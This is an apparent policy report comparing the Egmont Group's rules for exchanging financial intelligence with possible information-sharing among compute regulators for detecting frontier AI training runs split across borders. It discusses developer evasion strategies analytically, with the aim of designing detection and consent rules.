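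Codes alone do not keep the names secret, because anyone with a copy of the population register could run every name in it through the same function and see which codes appear on the list. The remedy is to make the codes so short that many people share each one. If a code had 20 binary digits, to take an invented figure, there would be about 1.05 million possible codes, and each would be shared on average by about 430 of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants. An outsider who found a code on the list would then learn very little about any one of those people.

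Short codes produce false matches. If one unit lists 10,000 people, they take up nearly 1 per cent of the possible codes. Another unit that checks 50,000 unrelated names against the list will then get about 475 matches by chance, which its analysts must separate from the real ones. Codes of 30 binary digits would allow over a billion combinations and probably produce one false match or none. But with more codes than inhabitants, many people would have a code of their own, and the anonymity would largely disappear. A unit can reduce false matches by adding a date of birth or other details in a later round. Spelling differences can still cause missed matches, because "Aleksandr" and "Alexander" give different codes unless the software treats them as one name.

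Matching avoids the problem with mass requests. A unit can check a name against the lists of every participating country without creating work for the other units, and a match gives it the specific link it needs to make a proper request. Matching would let the four units in the earlier example discover one another. However, it works only among units that have agreed to take part, and only on the records they have chosen to include.

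The Egmont Group is still developing its own matching system for the ESW. According to its annual report, the system is meant to increase efficiency through automation. At the 2023 meeting in Abu Dhabi, the Heads discussed privacy-enhancing technologies, which include anonymous matching. The units would need a common format for names in many scripts, and the Group's working group on information exchange still had to help prepare a "business model" for the system. A directive gave the EU's 27 units a legal basis for matching, but Egmont's members would each need a basis in their own national law, and some may not have one.

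FIU.net's history also shows that running a network for other agencies can create legal problems for the operator. Europol, the EU's police agency, ran FIU.net from 2016, carrying other agencies' messages much as FinCEN did. Under European law, this counted as processing personal data, and Europol was allowed to process data only on certain groups of people, such as suspects and convicted criminals. Many people named in STRs belong to none of those groups. In December 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, therefore ordered Europol to stop acting as the network's technical administrator. The Supervisor suspended the ban so that the network could continue while the EU found another operator, and the European Commission took over in 2021. The Commission relaunched FIU.net in February 2025, and the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority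 is due to take charge of it.

### How much do the units exchange?

The last three annual reports give the following totals.

| | 2022/2023 report | 2023/2024 report | 2024–2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members at the time | 170 | 177 | 182 |
| Requests between units | 24,951 | 22,013 | 22,625 |
| Spontaneous disclosures sent | 99,464 | 81,975 | 106,736 |
| STRs and similar reports received | 96.6 million | 20.4 million | 22.6 million |
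| Threshold reports received | 236 million | 405 million | 852 million |
| Cash transaction reports received | 249 million | 406 million | 305 million |
| STRs per request | about 3,900 | about 930 | about 1,000 |

The ratio of one request to a thousand STRs holds for the two most recent reports but not for the one before. The drop from 96.6 million STRs to 20.4 million more likely reflects which units answered the survey and what they counted than a fall in filing by banks. The 2022/2023 figures suggest another reason for caution, since they add up to the stated total of 591 million "reports received" only if they include the 99,464 disclosures that units sent.

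Not every unit replies to the survey. If the 139 that answered the latest one sent all 22,625 requests, they averaged 163 each, or about three a week. If the other 43 members sent as many on average, the total for all members would be close to 30,000. It is probably lower, because small units with little traffic seem more likely to skip the survey.

The number of requests has stayed roughly flat. Between the first and last of these reports, the Group gained 12 members and the number of threshold reports more than tripled, but the number of requests fell by 9 per cent. Some of the fall may come from missing replies, but the figures don't suggest that units ask each other more questions when they hold more data. Requests depend on how many cases analysts have time to open. In the 2022/2023 report, Jérôme Beaumont, the Group's Executive Secretary, put the number of analysts in all 170 units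 at the equivalent of 4,500 full-time staff, no more than the compliance department of one global bank. At the 2024 rate, that means about 5,000 STRs a year for each analyst, in addition to threshold reports and requests from foreign units.

### Speed, quality and usefulness

The Group's totals cover the requests that units sent, but not how many received a reply, how long replies took or whether they helped. The totals therefore don't show how often members meet the 30-day target. Most other evidence on how well the exchange works is indirect or concerns Europe.

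Online fraud is the clearest case in which the ordinary procedure is too slow. In a joint report with FATF and INTERPOL, summarised in its own 2023/2024 report, the Egmont Group says that authorities should act within 24 to 72 hours of a fraud to stop the proceeds disappearing. Thirty business days is at least fourteen times as long. The Group has therefore set up quicker arrangements alongside the ordinary procedure. One project dealt with business email compromise, in which a fraudster impersonates a supplier or a manager to divert a company's payment, and in 2024 the Group launched a wider rapid response programme for online fraud. INTERPOL runs a similar service for police forces. The ordinary procedure still suits the slower work of finding out who owns a company or where money went last year.

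The EU has set much tighter limits for its own members. A 2024 directive gives an FIU five working days to answer another over FIU.net if it already holds the information or can access it directly, and normally one working day in urgent cases. Member states have until July 2027 to apply the rule. The Egmont Group could hardly copy it, because its members are agencies that cannot change the laws and budgets that make some of them slow.

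FATF assesses international cooperation in its mutual evaluations, but it gives each country a single grade that also covers extradition and formal legal assistance between courts. A good grade therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the country's FIU answers requests from other FIUs. FATF, INTERPOL, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the Egmont Group jointly produced a handbook for complex laundering cases on informal cooperation, which is direct contact between agencies that avoids the formal route through courts and ministries. According to the Egmont Group, investigating and prosecuting complex laundering cases is "one of the least effective areas" of the global system. Slow exchange between FIUs is one possible cause, as are a shortage of investigators and the difficulty of proving laundering in court.

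Legal and technical obstacles have also slowed exchange even in Europe. In a 2019 report on cooperation between FIUs, the European Commission said that recurrent technical difficulties with FIU.net had made sharing more cumbersome. The legal scholar Foivi Mouzakiti argued in a 2020 article, *Cooperation between Financial Intelligence Units in the European Union*, that units also found it harder to cooperate because some applied the EU's general data protection rules and others the separate rules for police. The relaunch of FIU.net was a response to the technical difficulties. Differences in privacy law are a problem for the Egmont Group as well, since its members range from offices in finance ministries to police departments and operate under far more varied laws.

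The best-known criticism is that most reports are of little use. *From Suspicion to Action* (Europol, 2017) found that only about 10 per cent of the STRs filed in the EU led to further investigation, a share unchanged since 2006. If most reports do not lead to investigations at home, exchanging more of them will not necessarily catch more launderers, and automatic forwarding may simply pass one unit's backlog on to another. Defenders of the system reply that a report can sit unused for years and then turn out to matter, as the threshold reports on the Philippine mayor did. This is a better reason to keep reports where investigators can find them than to send them abroad in bulk. The Egmont Group's practice suits that purpose quite well, since a unit with a definite question can have another unit's old records searched.

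Better feedback between units would show how useful the exchange is, but the Principles call for it only on request and where possible or, when the disclosure was spontaneous, only after a successful case. A unit that forwards a thousand reports may hear back about two, without knowing whether the others were worthless, unread or still waiting for an analyst.

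## Would the same kind of exchange reveal a large training run?

The same kind of exchange would probably not reveal a large training run that the developer had split across borders. The Egmont Group's rules work for a unit that already has a suspect, and a split run may not give any regulator a reason to suspect the developer.

Suppose a developer in Singapore wants to train a model with 2.4 × 10^26 operations without attracting attention. It sets up subsidiaries in Canada, Norway and Malaysia under unrelated names, and each rents hardware from a local compute provider. Each provider supplies 8 × 10^25 operations, which takes about 13,000 of the chips in the earlier example running for 90 days. Suppose also that all four countries belong to a network of compute regulators with Egmont's rules, and that each requires providers to report any customer whose training passes a threshold.

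No country has such a rule yet, but the example depends on one. The EU's AI Act counts all the compute that goes into a model, wherever the training happens, so an honest developer planning to sell the model there would report the full 2.4 × 10^26 operations itself. Splitting the run helps a developer that ignores such a duty, or one that operates where the law counts only domestic compute. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the money launderer's practice of breaking a large deposit into several that each fall below the reporting limit.

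With a threshold of 10^26, none of the three providers files anything, so the regulators have no reports to exchange, match or pool. The threshold therefore has to be well below the size of run that worries them. At 10^25 all three providers file, and the developer would need at least 24 providers to avoid any filing. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a well-placed threshold would force a customer to use more than ten providers to avoid it. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. But a company far too small to host the whole run could rent out a share of 10^25, which takes only about 1,600 chips for 90 days.

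### Asking, telling and matching

With the lower threshold, the Canadian regulator has a report that a new company rented 13,000 chips for three months. The rental is lawful, and the total computation is below 10^26 operations. To send a request to Norway under Egmont's rules, a Canadian official would have to describe her case and explain its link with Norway, but she has neither a case nor a link. The rules also discourage sending requests to every member.

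If a former employee tipped her off, the request would work rather well. She could name the Norwegian subsidiary, and her counterpart could get the provider's usage records. But even an interim answer could take the six weeks Egmont's target allows. By then the run would be nearly half finished, even if she sent the request on its first day.

Spontaneous disclosures would work better if regulators sent them to the parent company's home country, in this case Singapore. Singapore's regulator would then hold all three reports and could add them up. EU financial intelligence units (FIUs) already forward reports that concern another member state in much the same way. The scheme would work only if every provider had correctly identified the customer's ultimate owner and three officials each decided to forward a report that looked ordinary. Compulsory forwarding would remove the second difficulty.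 Even so, the other three countries would learn nothing unless Singapore told them, and the scheme would fail if Singapore were not a member or if its government backed the developer.

Matching customers' names would find nothing because the three subsidiaries have different names. Regulators would have to match on the ultimate owner. Each would then learn that the other two held information on the same group, but would have to send a request to find out how much.

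Matching would also be much less private for AI developers. FIU.net's codes can protect a bank customer because hundreds of people might share the same code. But Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations includes only 12 developers. Anyone who obtained a regulator's codes could run those 12 names through the same function and see which codes matched.

### Adding up the reports

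If reports were pooled and sorted by ultimate owner, the total of 2.4 × 10^26 would appear as soon as the third report arrived, without anyone having to suspect the owner first. The reports would need to use a common unit and common rules about what counts as training, and to give the dates of each job and a reliable identifier for the owner. The figures could be approximate. If each report were wrong by up to 30 per cent, the margin that the European Commission allows, the true total would still lie between 1.7 and 3.1 × 10^26.

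But a total is only a reason to ask questions, because a company that trained three separate models of 8 × 10^25 operations would produce the same figure. The largest developers would always be over the line, because they run many experiments alongside their main training runs. The total would be most useful for a company not known to work at this scale. For the others, regulators would need evidence that the jobs were part of one training run, such as overlapping dates or heavy data traffic between the sites.

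Seferis and Fist build their detection method on this kind of evidence. They assume that providers know who their customers are and record the hardware each job uses, its duration and the data that flows in and out. They also assume that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, perhaps with a code in place of the customer's name. They conclude that, on those assumptions, detection is "probably both feasible and practical". They regard the reporting as technically easy and agreement between governments as the main obstacle. A determined developer might still finish a run, but they count the method as a success if it stretches the work to three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then.

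The method could miss a training run in two ways. First, a customer might disguise training as inference, the everyday running of a finished model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that the defence against splitting then "collapses", because it depends on each host recognising training on its own chips. Second, if three independent companies pooled their hardware for a joint run, each owner's total would be 8 × 10^25 and nothing would stand out.

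### Can a developer train across distant sites?

The hypothetical case matters only if a developer can train one model in three places, which is difficult because the chips must communicate. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on a different part of the data, and all the groups must combine their results before starting the next step. High-speed links carry these results within a data center, but chips in different data centers may sit idle while the results travel.

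Companies with their own cables have largely solved the problem of training one model across several sites. Lockwood's *multicluster training* quotes Thomas Kurian of Google as saying that Gemini trained "across multiple sites". The chipmaker NVIDIA reported a test on a model with 340 billion parameters at two data centers. A signal took 21 milliseconds to go there and back, and training was over 96 per cent as efficient as at a single site. NVIDIA sells networking equipment for this purpose, so it had an interest in the result.

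Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 operations, about 200 times the size of the invented one, spread over 23 American sites linked by 4,800 km of fiber. Each step would take about 4.8 seconds to compute, and combining the results would take about 0.22 seconds, so training would last at most 5 per cent longer than at one site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of what the data centers would cost to build. It would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, so the design could not be copied across an ocean, although the invented run would need much less capacity.

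A customer using three unrelated providers would have to link them over something closer to an ordinary internet connection. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each, sending a full set of updates at 5 gigabits per second takes 3,200 seconds, or almost an hour. If a training step takes 30 seconds, synchronising after every step would make the run about a hundred times slower.

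A method called DiLoCo avoids this problem by synchronising less often. Each site starts from the same copy of the model, trains alone for many steps, and sends the difference between its old and new parameters. The system averages these differences and applies the result to the shared model. With 500 steps between exchanges, the three sites would train for a little over four hours at a time, and the hour-long transfer could run in the background.

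Researchers have tested such methods on fairly small models:

- Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters, with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Their system keeps going when one site drops out, and it can mix different generations of chip.
- Google DeepMind (2026) used the same method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.
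- Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, reported training a model with 107 billion parameters over a link of 1 gigabit per second, 357 times faster than with the standard way of combining results.

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), the largest of the 9-billion-parameter tests used about 8 × 10^21 operations, some 30,000 times fewer than 2.4 × 10^26. Splitting training across sites also lowers the model's quality. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that going from one site to eight has the same effect as training with 1.5 times less compute. Three sites should lose less than eight, but the developer would still have to rent extra hardware to make up for the loss.

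Volunteers who pool spare computers over the internet are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that their largest runs had used at most 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the frontier. These runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs have grown five-fold. If that continued through 2026, the largest would reach about 10^25 operations, enough to pass the EU's threshold but only a twentieth of the invented run. Epoch AI doubts that such networks will gather enough hardware to catch up this decade.

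A developer can avoid the communication problem by training in one country after another. It could train for 90 days in Canada, copy the partly trained model to Norway for another 90 days, then copy it to Malaysia for the last 90. Each copy of a trillion parameters would take about an hour at 5 gigabits per second. Seferis and Fist call this approach the most straightforward and affordable way to split a run. The run would take nine months, half the 18 months they regard as the longest a developer would accept. The evidence on training across distant sites therefore matters much more for how fast a split run could go than for whether one is possible.

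Few developers need to split a run of this size for technical reasons. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so the site could finish the invented run in about two weeks. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses and to split training across sites only when no single site has enough power, which it thinks likely for clusters above 10 gigawatts. A run split between three unrelated providers in three countries would be unusual, and regulators who saw one could reasonably ask why. A developer that wanted only secrecy might find it simpler to train in a country that requires no reports.

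### Few reports, all alike

Egmont's selective exchange suits the reports that its members hold. Training-run reports would be different in almost every respect.

| | Suspicious transaction reports (STRs) | Training-run reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number in a year | 22.6 million in 2024 | On a high forecast, fewer than 80 new models above 10^25 operations |
| Trigger | A bank's suspicion | The size of the run |
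| Subject | Individual customers and companies | A small number of AI developers |
| Content | An account of what looked wrong | Standard figures for hardware, dates and operations |
| A single report, read alone | May point to a crime | Usually describes ordinary business |

The Egmont Group had 182 members, according to its 2024–2025 report. If every unit sent each suspicious transaction report to the 181 others, they would make about 4.1 billion deliveries a year. Most would be useless to the recipients, and many would spread unproven suspicions about private people, so it makes sense for units to send only what a case requires.

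Suppose that each of 80 new models a year produced four reports, one from the developer and three from providers, for a total of 320. Copying all of them to 20 regulators would take 6,400 deliveries, under a third of the 22,625 requests that Egmont's members sent in 2024. Each regulator would have about six reports a week to read, so the objection that mass requests waste the recipients' time would hardly apply.

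The real number of reports would be higher, because a threshold low enough to catch split runs would also catch experiments and smaller models, and providers that couldn't distinguish training from inference would report both. But if the reports used standard figures, software could add up 32,000 of them as easily as 320. Suspicious transaction reports are harder to process in bulk because someone has to read the narrative in each one.

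### The price of a leak

Copying every report to everyone takes little staff time but makes secrets harder to protect. The reports need not contain the most valuable secrets, because a provider can measure compute without seeing the model's design or training data, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes. But a rival could use the size and start date of a run to estimate when a company's next model will be ready, and a foreign intelligence service that had the site's address would know where to look for the model's weights. Removing the company's name would not help much because so few developers work at this scale.

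More copies of the reports also mean more places to steal them from. Suppose each of 20 regulators has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious breach each year. The chance of at least one breach is then 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. That breach would expose one country's developers if each regulator kept only its own reports, but every country's developers if each held a full set. One central store with the same 1 per cent chance of a breach would be safer than 20 full copies, provided that a thief could not get in through a member's account.

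Regulators could reduce the damage by sharing only the owner, the number of operations and the dates, which are enough to compute a total. They could withhold the site's address and security arrangements until somebody had a reason to ask.

They could even get the total without showing each other their figures. For example, Canada, Norway and Malaysia might each hold a figure of 8 for the same owner, in units of 10^25. Canada picks a secret random number, say 413, adds its 8 and sends 421 to Norway. Norway adds its 8 and sends 429 to Malaysia, which adds its 8 and returns 437 to Canada. Canada subtracts 413 and announces the total of 24, well over the limit of 10. The numbers Norway and Malaysia receive along the way don't reveal the other countries' figures.

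Canada and Malaysia could still work out Norway's figure by sharing what they know, and in a group of three, each member learns the combined total of the other two. The regulators would also have to repeat the sum for every company on an agreed list, including those on which they held no reports, because taking part would otherwise reveal that a report existed. The method would not detect a company that was not on the list.

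### False and missing reports

An FIU can compare a bank's report with other records, but it can seldom tell whether the report is true. It is even less likely to notice when a bank fails to file one. Banks are usually inspected by a supervisor, and only 70 of the 139 units in the Egmont Group's 2025 survey also had that role. Payments at least leave a record at both ends, so the receiving bank may report what the sending bank did not.

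A training run has no equivalent of the second bank in a transfer, but its building, power supply and thousands of chips limit what a developer can plausibly claim. The 13,000 chips in Norway could perform at most about 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the report gave a total of 10^25, the customer would have paid for the hardware and used 5 per cent of its capacity, and the regulator could reasonably ask why.

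Electricity use is another check, though splitting a run weakens it. At the rate implied by Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design, 13,000 chips would draw about 35 megawatts. Epoch AI put xAI's Memphis site at 350 megawatts before its expansion, and a load a tenth that size would be easy to miss among ordinary data centers. Power readings inside a data center can help distinguish training from inference. Training includes a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model. That step takes about twice as many operations as producing an answer, so it uses more energy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* treats this as a physical constraint that evaders cannot escape. But the hardware's operator supplies the readings, so an operator hiding a run is harder to monitor than a customer hiding one.

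Stronger checks require access to the data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require building special verification hardware and installing it on site. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes a treaty halting advanced AI development and proposes letting the United States and China inspect sites at random or on suspicion. It argues that network traffic at one site could lead inspectors to the rest of a hidden network, even if the evader disguised some of the traffic. Egmont's rules give a unit no right to inspect anything in another member's country.

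Missing reports are the more immediate problem, because many potential filers have no duty to file. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that American cloud providers have no binding obligation to verify their customers or to share what they know with the government. If the developer in the invented case replaced its Canadian provider with an American one, the two remaining reports in the store would total 1.6 × 10^26. That would still set off an alarm, but with two American providers the total would fall to 8 × 10^25, too low to trigger one. Regulators could look for such gaps by comparing the reports with a list of large data centers, whereas an FIU has no similar list of places where money might be hidden.

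Exchange can also expose false reports. If the developer told one regulator that its run used 8 × 10^25 operations and told another that it used 2.4 × 10^26, neither could detect the contradiction without the other's report. Each additional recipient might hold a conflicting figure, which is a modest argument for sending reports widely.

### Starting with exchange

The reasons to begin with Egmont-style exchange are mainly practical. At present only the European Commission receives routine notices of how much compute a model took, so a shared database opened tomorrow would contain little besides those notices. A network for requests would already be useful. California's officials could ask the AI Office about a developer they both regulate, once California's law allowed it, and each side would keep control of its own files. The agencies would learn whom to call and could agree on a standard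 form before anybody had to trust a shared database. Egmont began as an informal forum and had no charter for 12 years. Regulators with a shared database would need a way to make requests anyway, because a total from the pooled reports would only show them whom to ask about.

The case against copying Egmont is that the network would do only the easy part of the job, and people might think it was doing all of it. Regulators most need help finding runs that nobody suspects, but requests begin with a suspicion. Egmont's record is discouraging. Its members' requests did not increase as their threshold reports multiplied, and 30 years after its first meeting the Group was still developing its matching system. Compute regulators that copied the whole model could spend years building good working relations without ever adding up the compute reported in different countries.

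The second case is stronger, because the remedy takes little work when there are few reports. Members could begin by sharing reports on request, and also agree to send each other a short notice of every run above a low threshold, giving its owner, size and dates. Each regulator would keep the fuller report until another asked for it. In the invented example, the notices would give all four regulators the total of 2.4 × 10^26, and the Canadian official would have a reason to write to Norway.

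## Who may use shared information, and would the consent rule suit training-run reports?

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) needs prior consent from the foreign unit that provided information before passing it to another authority or using it for anything other than the agreed purpose. Compute regulators could adopt this rule for the notices and reports they send one another. They would have to write their own list of purposes, because the Egmont Group's purposes all concern crime and a large training run is normally lawful. The rule also works badly for pooled reports, because one finding may draw on reports from ten countries, and any of them could refuse consent.

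### The rule step by step

Section 3.1 of the Egmont Group's charter lets units exchange information freely for their own analysis but forbids "dissemination or use of the information for any other purpose without prior consent" of the unit that provided it. The Egmont Group's Principles, as revised in July 2025, turn this rule into a series of duties. In the earlier example, a Polish analyst asked the Cypriot unit who owned a company that had received €2 million from a car dealer in Warsaw.

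- Under Principle 24 she gives the reason for her request and, as far as possible, the purpose for which she will use the answer.
- Under Principle 29 the Cypriot reply should state who may receive the information and what they may do with it.
- Under Principle 38 the Polish unit may use the owner's name only for the purpose it gave. It needs authorisation before it tells any other authority or third party. It also needs authorisation for any administrative, investigative, prosecutorial or judicial use beyond those the Cypriots first approved.
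- Under Principle 32 the Cypriots should give that consent promptly and "to the largest extent possible".
- Under Principle 41, if the Polish police can search the unit's database themselves, the unit must store the Cypriot reply so that they can open it only as far as the Cypriots have agreed.

Principle 41 is new and addresses a weakness. The European Commission's *On improving cooperation between EU Financial Intelligence units* (2017) describes some units that mostly give the police access to their databases and support police investigations. An analyst in such a unit who saved a foreign reply in the usual way would have made it available to the police without deciding to. Principle 29 is also new, so until 2025 a unit could properly send a reply without saying who was allowed to see it.

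Principle 38 repeats almost word for word a paragraph in the note to FATF's Recommendation 40, which CFATF reproduces. The rule therefore binds countries through FATF as well as agencies through the Egmont Group.

The request is also sensitive, because it reveals to the Cypriot unit that Poland suspects a named car dealer, and the unit may need to approach a bank to answer it. The Egmont Group's non-binding *Operational Guidance for FIU Activities and the Exchange of Information* (2024) therefore advises the requesting unit to state whether the receiving unit may show the request to third parties.

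The right to consent belongs to the agency that provided the information. Neither the customer nor the bank that filed the report has a say. In its 2019 review of cooperation between FIUs, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2019)371* (2019), the European Commission noted that Egmont's rules cover confidentiality, security and restrictions on use. They do not guarantee enforceable rights for people named in the data. This gap matters more for training-run reports, where the subject is a company with lawyers and a commercial interest in whether the agency consents.

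### Refusal, and silence

Principle 32 gives four grounds on which a provider may refuse consent to onward use:

- The use would fall outside the scope of its own laws on money laundering and terrorist financing.
- It could impair a criminal investigation.
- It would be clearly disproportionate to the legitimate interests of a person, a company or the provider's own state.
- It would otherwise conflict with fundamental principles of its national law.

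The legitimate-interests ground for refusing consent is the widest, because it lets a unit weigh the interests of its own government. A unit that refuses must say so explicitly and explain why.

A unit may not refuse a request merely because it also involves tax. But if its money-laundering law does not cover the tax offence in question, it could answer the request and then refuse consent for the answer to be passed to the foreign tax office.

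The Egmont Group's 2013 text had the same four grounds for refusal, the same instruction to consent promptly, and a duty to explain a refusal. It had no rule for a unit that never replied, so a unit could block an investigation abroad without refusing consent. For example, if the Cypriot unit sent the owner's name but never answered whether the police could have it, the Polish unit could not pass it on to them.

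In May 2022 the Heads of FIU changed this. A unit that requests information may now assume consent to pass it on to the authorities named in the request, unless the provider explicitly refuses. For example, if a Polish analyst tells the Cypriot unit in her request that the information is for the economic crime police in Warsaw, she can forward it to them unless the Cypriot unit objects in its reply. If she later wants to send it to the tax office, which she didn't name, she has to ask again.

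The amendment came out of a project on obstacles to exchanging information. According to the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2021/2022*, operational work had shown that obstacles remained, particularly when several units exchanged information or one wanted to pass it on. The Group also drew up a glossary because units were interpreting the same terms differently, and it feared that this was harming cooperation.

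Assumed consent covers the authorities "indicated in the request", so it does not apply to spontaneous disclosures, which involve no request. Disclosures far outnumber requests, so most of what passes between units falls outside the amendment. Under the Egmont Group's suggested cover letter for disclosures, the information is for intelligence purposes only, and the recipient promises not to pass it on without written permission.

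### Does assumed consent fit the charter?

At first sight, assumed consent doesn't satisfy the charter, which requires prior consent without exception. The Egmont Group's glossary, which the 2025 Principles keep in force until the Heads agree on new definitions, describes prior consent as a unit permitting dissemination in advance. A unit that hasn't replied has not obviously given that permission.

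The two texts probably fit together. Under section 3.1, members exchange information following the basic rules in the Principles, so the section seems to leave the details to the Principles. These are binding and treat silence as agreement, and each unit has accepted that rule in advance by belonging to the group. The provider also knows who will receive the information, because the request names the recipient, and it can stop the transfer with a one-sentence reply. When the Heads revised the charter in November 2025, more than three years after the amendment, they left the ban unchanged, presumably because they saw no conflict.

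But the sample request form in the Group's guidance, revised in May 2024, does not support this reading. In it, the requesting unit promises not to disclose the information outside its agency without "prior written permission". If the reply does not address further sharing, the form bars an analyst who signed it from forwarding the information to another agency, even though the Principles would allow it. A provider whose national law requires written permission would have good reason to enforce that promise.

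Principle 29 may make the question less important. If every reply states its permitted uses, the asking unit doesn't have to interpret silence. It would still be sensible for that unit to ask for consent in its original request, as the guidance recommends for urgent cases in particular. It then has to say which institution will receive the information, for what purpose and why.

### Leads and evidence

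Consent to show information to the police does not necessarily include consent to use it in court. The Egmont Group's glossary distinguishes intelligence use from other uses. A unit or a police force uses information for intelligence purposes when it helps with analysis or provides a lead, but not when it serves as or supports evidence. Use in a legal proceeding counts as a judicial, prosecutorial or administrative purpose, and use expressly to gather evidence counts as an investigative one. In the slides *International Co-operation*, Osborne (2022), a liaison officer at the British tax authority, listed the Egmont Group among bodies that exchange information on an "intelligence only basis".

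Suppose the Cypriots reply that the company belongs to the dealer's brother-in-law, and allow the Polish police to use this as a lead. The police now know which company file they need, and a Polish prosecutor requests it from the Cypriot authorities through formal legal assistance. The certified copy goes before the court. The unit's message is not used as evidence, so neither the judge nor the dealer needs to know which bank reported the suspicion.

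The line between a lead and evidence is less clear than the glossary suggests. When police learn from a lead exactly which document to demand, the lead is, in a sense, already a means of gathering evidence. According to the glossary's footnotes, the distinction also holds only as far as the national legal system allows.

### How the rule has worked

The fullest evidence comes from a 2016 study of the obstacles that the EU's units faced. The Italian unit led the study, all the others contributed, and the European Commission summarised it in 2017. The units reported three problems with onward use of shared information.

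Some units refused consent without good reason. This happened often when the foreign investigation concerned a different crime from the one in the original request, when the two countries defined the crime differently, or when the case involved tax. Units also seem to have refused because an investigation or court case was open, whether or not disclosure could have harmed it, although Principle 32 allows such a refusal only when disclosure could cause harm.

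The second problem was delay. Many units needed clearance from another body, often the police, before sharing information even for intelligence purposes, and that body could refuse or stall without giving reasons. The foreign unit then had to wait for an agency it had no dealings with.

Some police forces and courts also ignored the sending unit's restrictions and treated its information as formal evidence. In response, some units refused to share at all or banned any onward use, rather than give consent with conditions. This is probably the most important of the three findings for anyone copying the rule, because cautious providers won't give any permission if nobody can enforce its limits.

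The study is limited because the units were describing themselves and one another, and the summary lists kinds of obstacle without counting cases. The units supplied their information before June 2016, before a new directive on money laundering applied and long before the Egmont Group introduced assumed consent. Obstacles may well be smaller among EU members, which share a good deal of law, than elsewhere in the Group.

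A project on the financing of ISIL found that several participating FIUs could not share information with foreign units, either bilaterally or multilaterally, while an investigation or a request for legal assistance was under way. The Egmont Group objects that this stops exchange just when it could be most useful. In 2024 it added to its guidance that a unit legally unable to consent should look for another route, such as encouraging the two countries' police forces to talk directly. That advice came two years after the amendment on assumed consent, which evidently had not removed the problem.

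Assumed consent may also have encouraged units to refuse onward use by default. Because silence now counts as agreement, a unit that must wait for police clearance is safest ending every reply with a standard refusal. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often units do this. Open breaches also happen, and Colombia's unit lost its access to the secure network because of one.

### Country A tells Country B about a training run

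Suppose the 20,000-chip run from the first invented example, which starts on 1 March and should reach about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, belongs to a laboratory in Country A. Country A's compute regulator holds a report on the run. The laboratory plans to sell the model in Country B and has filed a notice there too, so B's regulator asks A's regulator for the report to check that it matches the notice. A's regulator sends it.

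Other agencies in B soon hear of the report. The export-control office wants to know whether the chips reached the site legally. Military planners want the location and the date, because a powerful model will exist there in June. The industry ministry wants to warn B's own AI companies that a competitor is about three months from finishing.

Under Egmont's rule, all three agencies would have to wait for A's consent, because B requested the report to check a notice and none of them would use it for that. B's regulator would have to write to A, naming each agency and its purpose, and A could agree to the first agency's use and refuse the others'. But if B had named the export-control office in its original request and A had replied without addressing onward use, B could assume consent for that office. A's staff would therefore have to read the list of recipients in every request carefully.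 The short notices that regulators might send each other automatically would resemble spontaneous disclosures, so assumed consent would not apply to them.

The consent rule has less effect if the agency that receives the reports also has other responsibilities. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed in 2024 to collect reports on training runs, also administers export controls. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, which receives safety submissions, also promotes the country's AI industry. Such a regulator could use a report for export control or industrial policy without passing it to another authority. It would still be required to use the report only for the stated purpose, but outsiders could not easily tell whether it had complied.

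Misuse of a training-run report would also be harder to detect than misuse of a report in a laundering case. When police misuse a bank report, it may appear in a charge sheet or in court, where the unit that provided it can notice. An industry minister who brings forward a subsidy because a report shows that a rival's model is due in June has acted just as improperly, but the provider would have difficulty telling that subsidy from any other.

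The distinction between leads and evidence, by contrast, would suit compute regulators rather well. If A's report shows 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the laboratory told B it was using 6 × 10^25, B's regulator has a lead. It can then use its own powers over companies that sell in its market to demand the laboratory's records, and impose a fine based on those records, so A's report need never appear in the case. The European Commission already has such powers. This would fail only for laboratories that do no business in B, which B could seldom fine anyway.

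### What purpose could a compute network name?

Egmont's members can cite "money laundering" in a request and be understood everywhere, because FATF requires every country to make it a crime. Compute regulators have no equivalent term. "National security" would permit almost any use, and "AI safety" would also be too loose to restrain anyone, because military planners could argue, perhaps sincerely, that knowing about a foreign laboratory's next model is a matter of safety.

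A purpose has to be narrow enough that an official can tell when a use falls outside it. At least three would pass that test:

- checking whether a company's reports to different regulators agree, and whether it has filed everywhere it should
- adding up the computation of one owner, to find a training run split across borders
- tracing which training run produced a model that has caused a serious incident.

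The network would also need to define these purposes by its own threshold and not by national law. EU units refused consent when the conduct was a crime in only one of the two countries. The same problem would arise with a run of 5 × 10^25 operations if B required reports above 10^25 and A only above 10^26. If A could refuse consent because its own law did not cover such a run, B would lose A's help with most of the runs that only B regulates.

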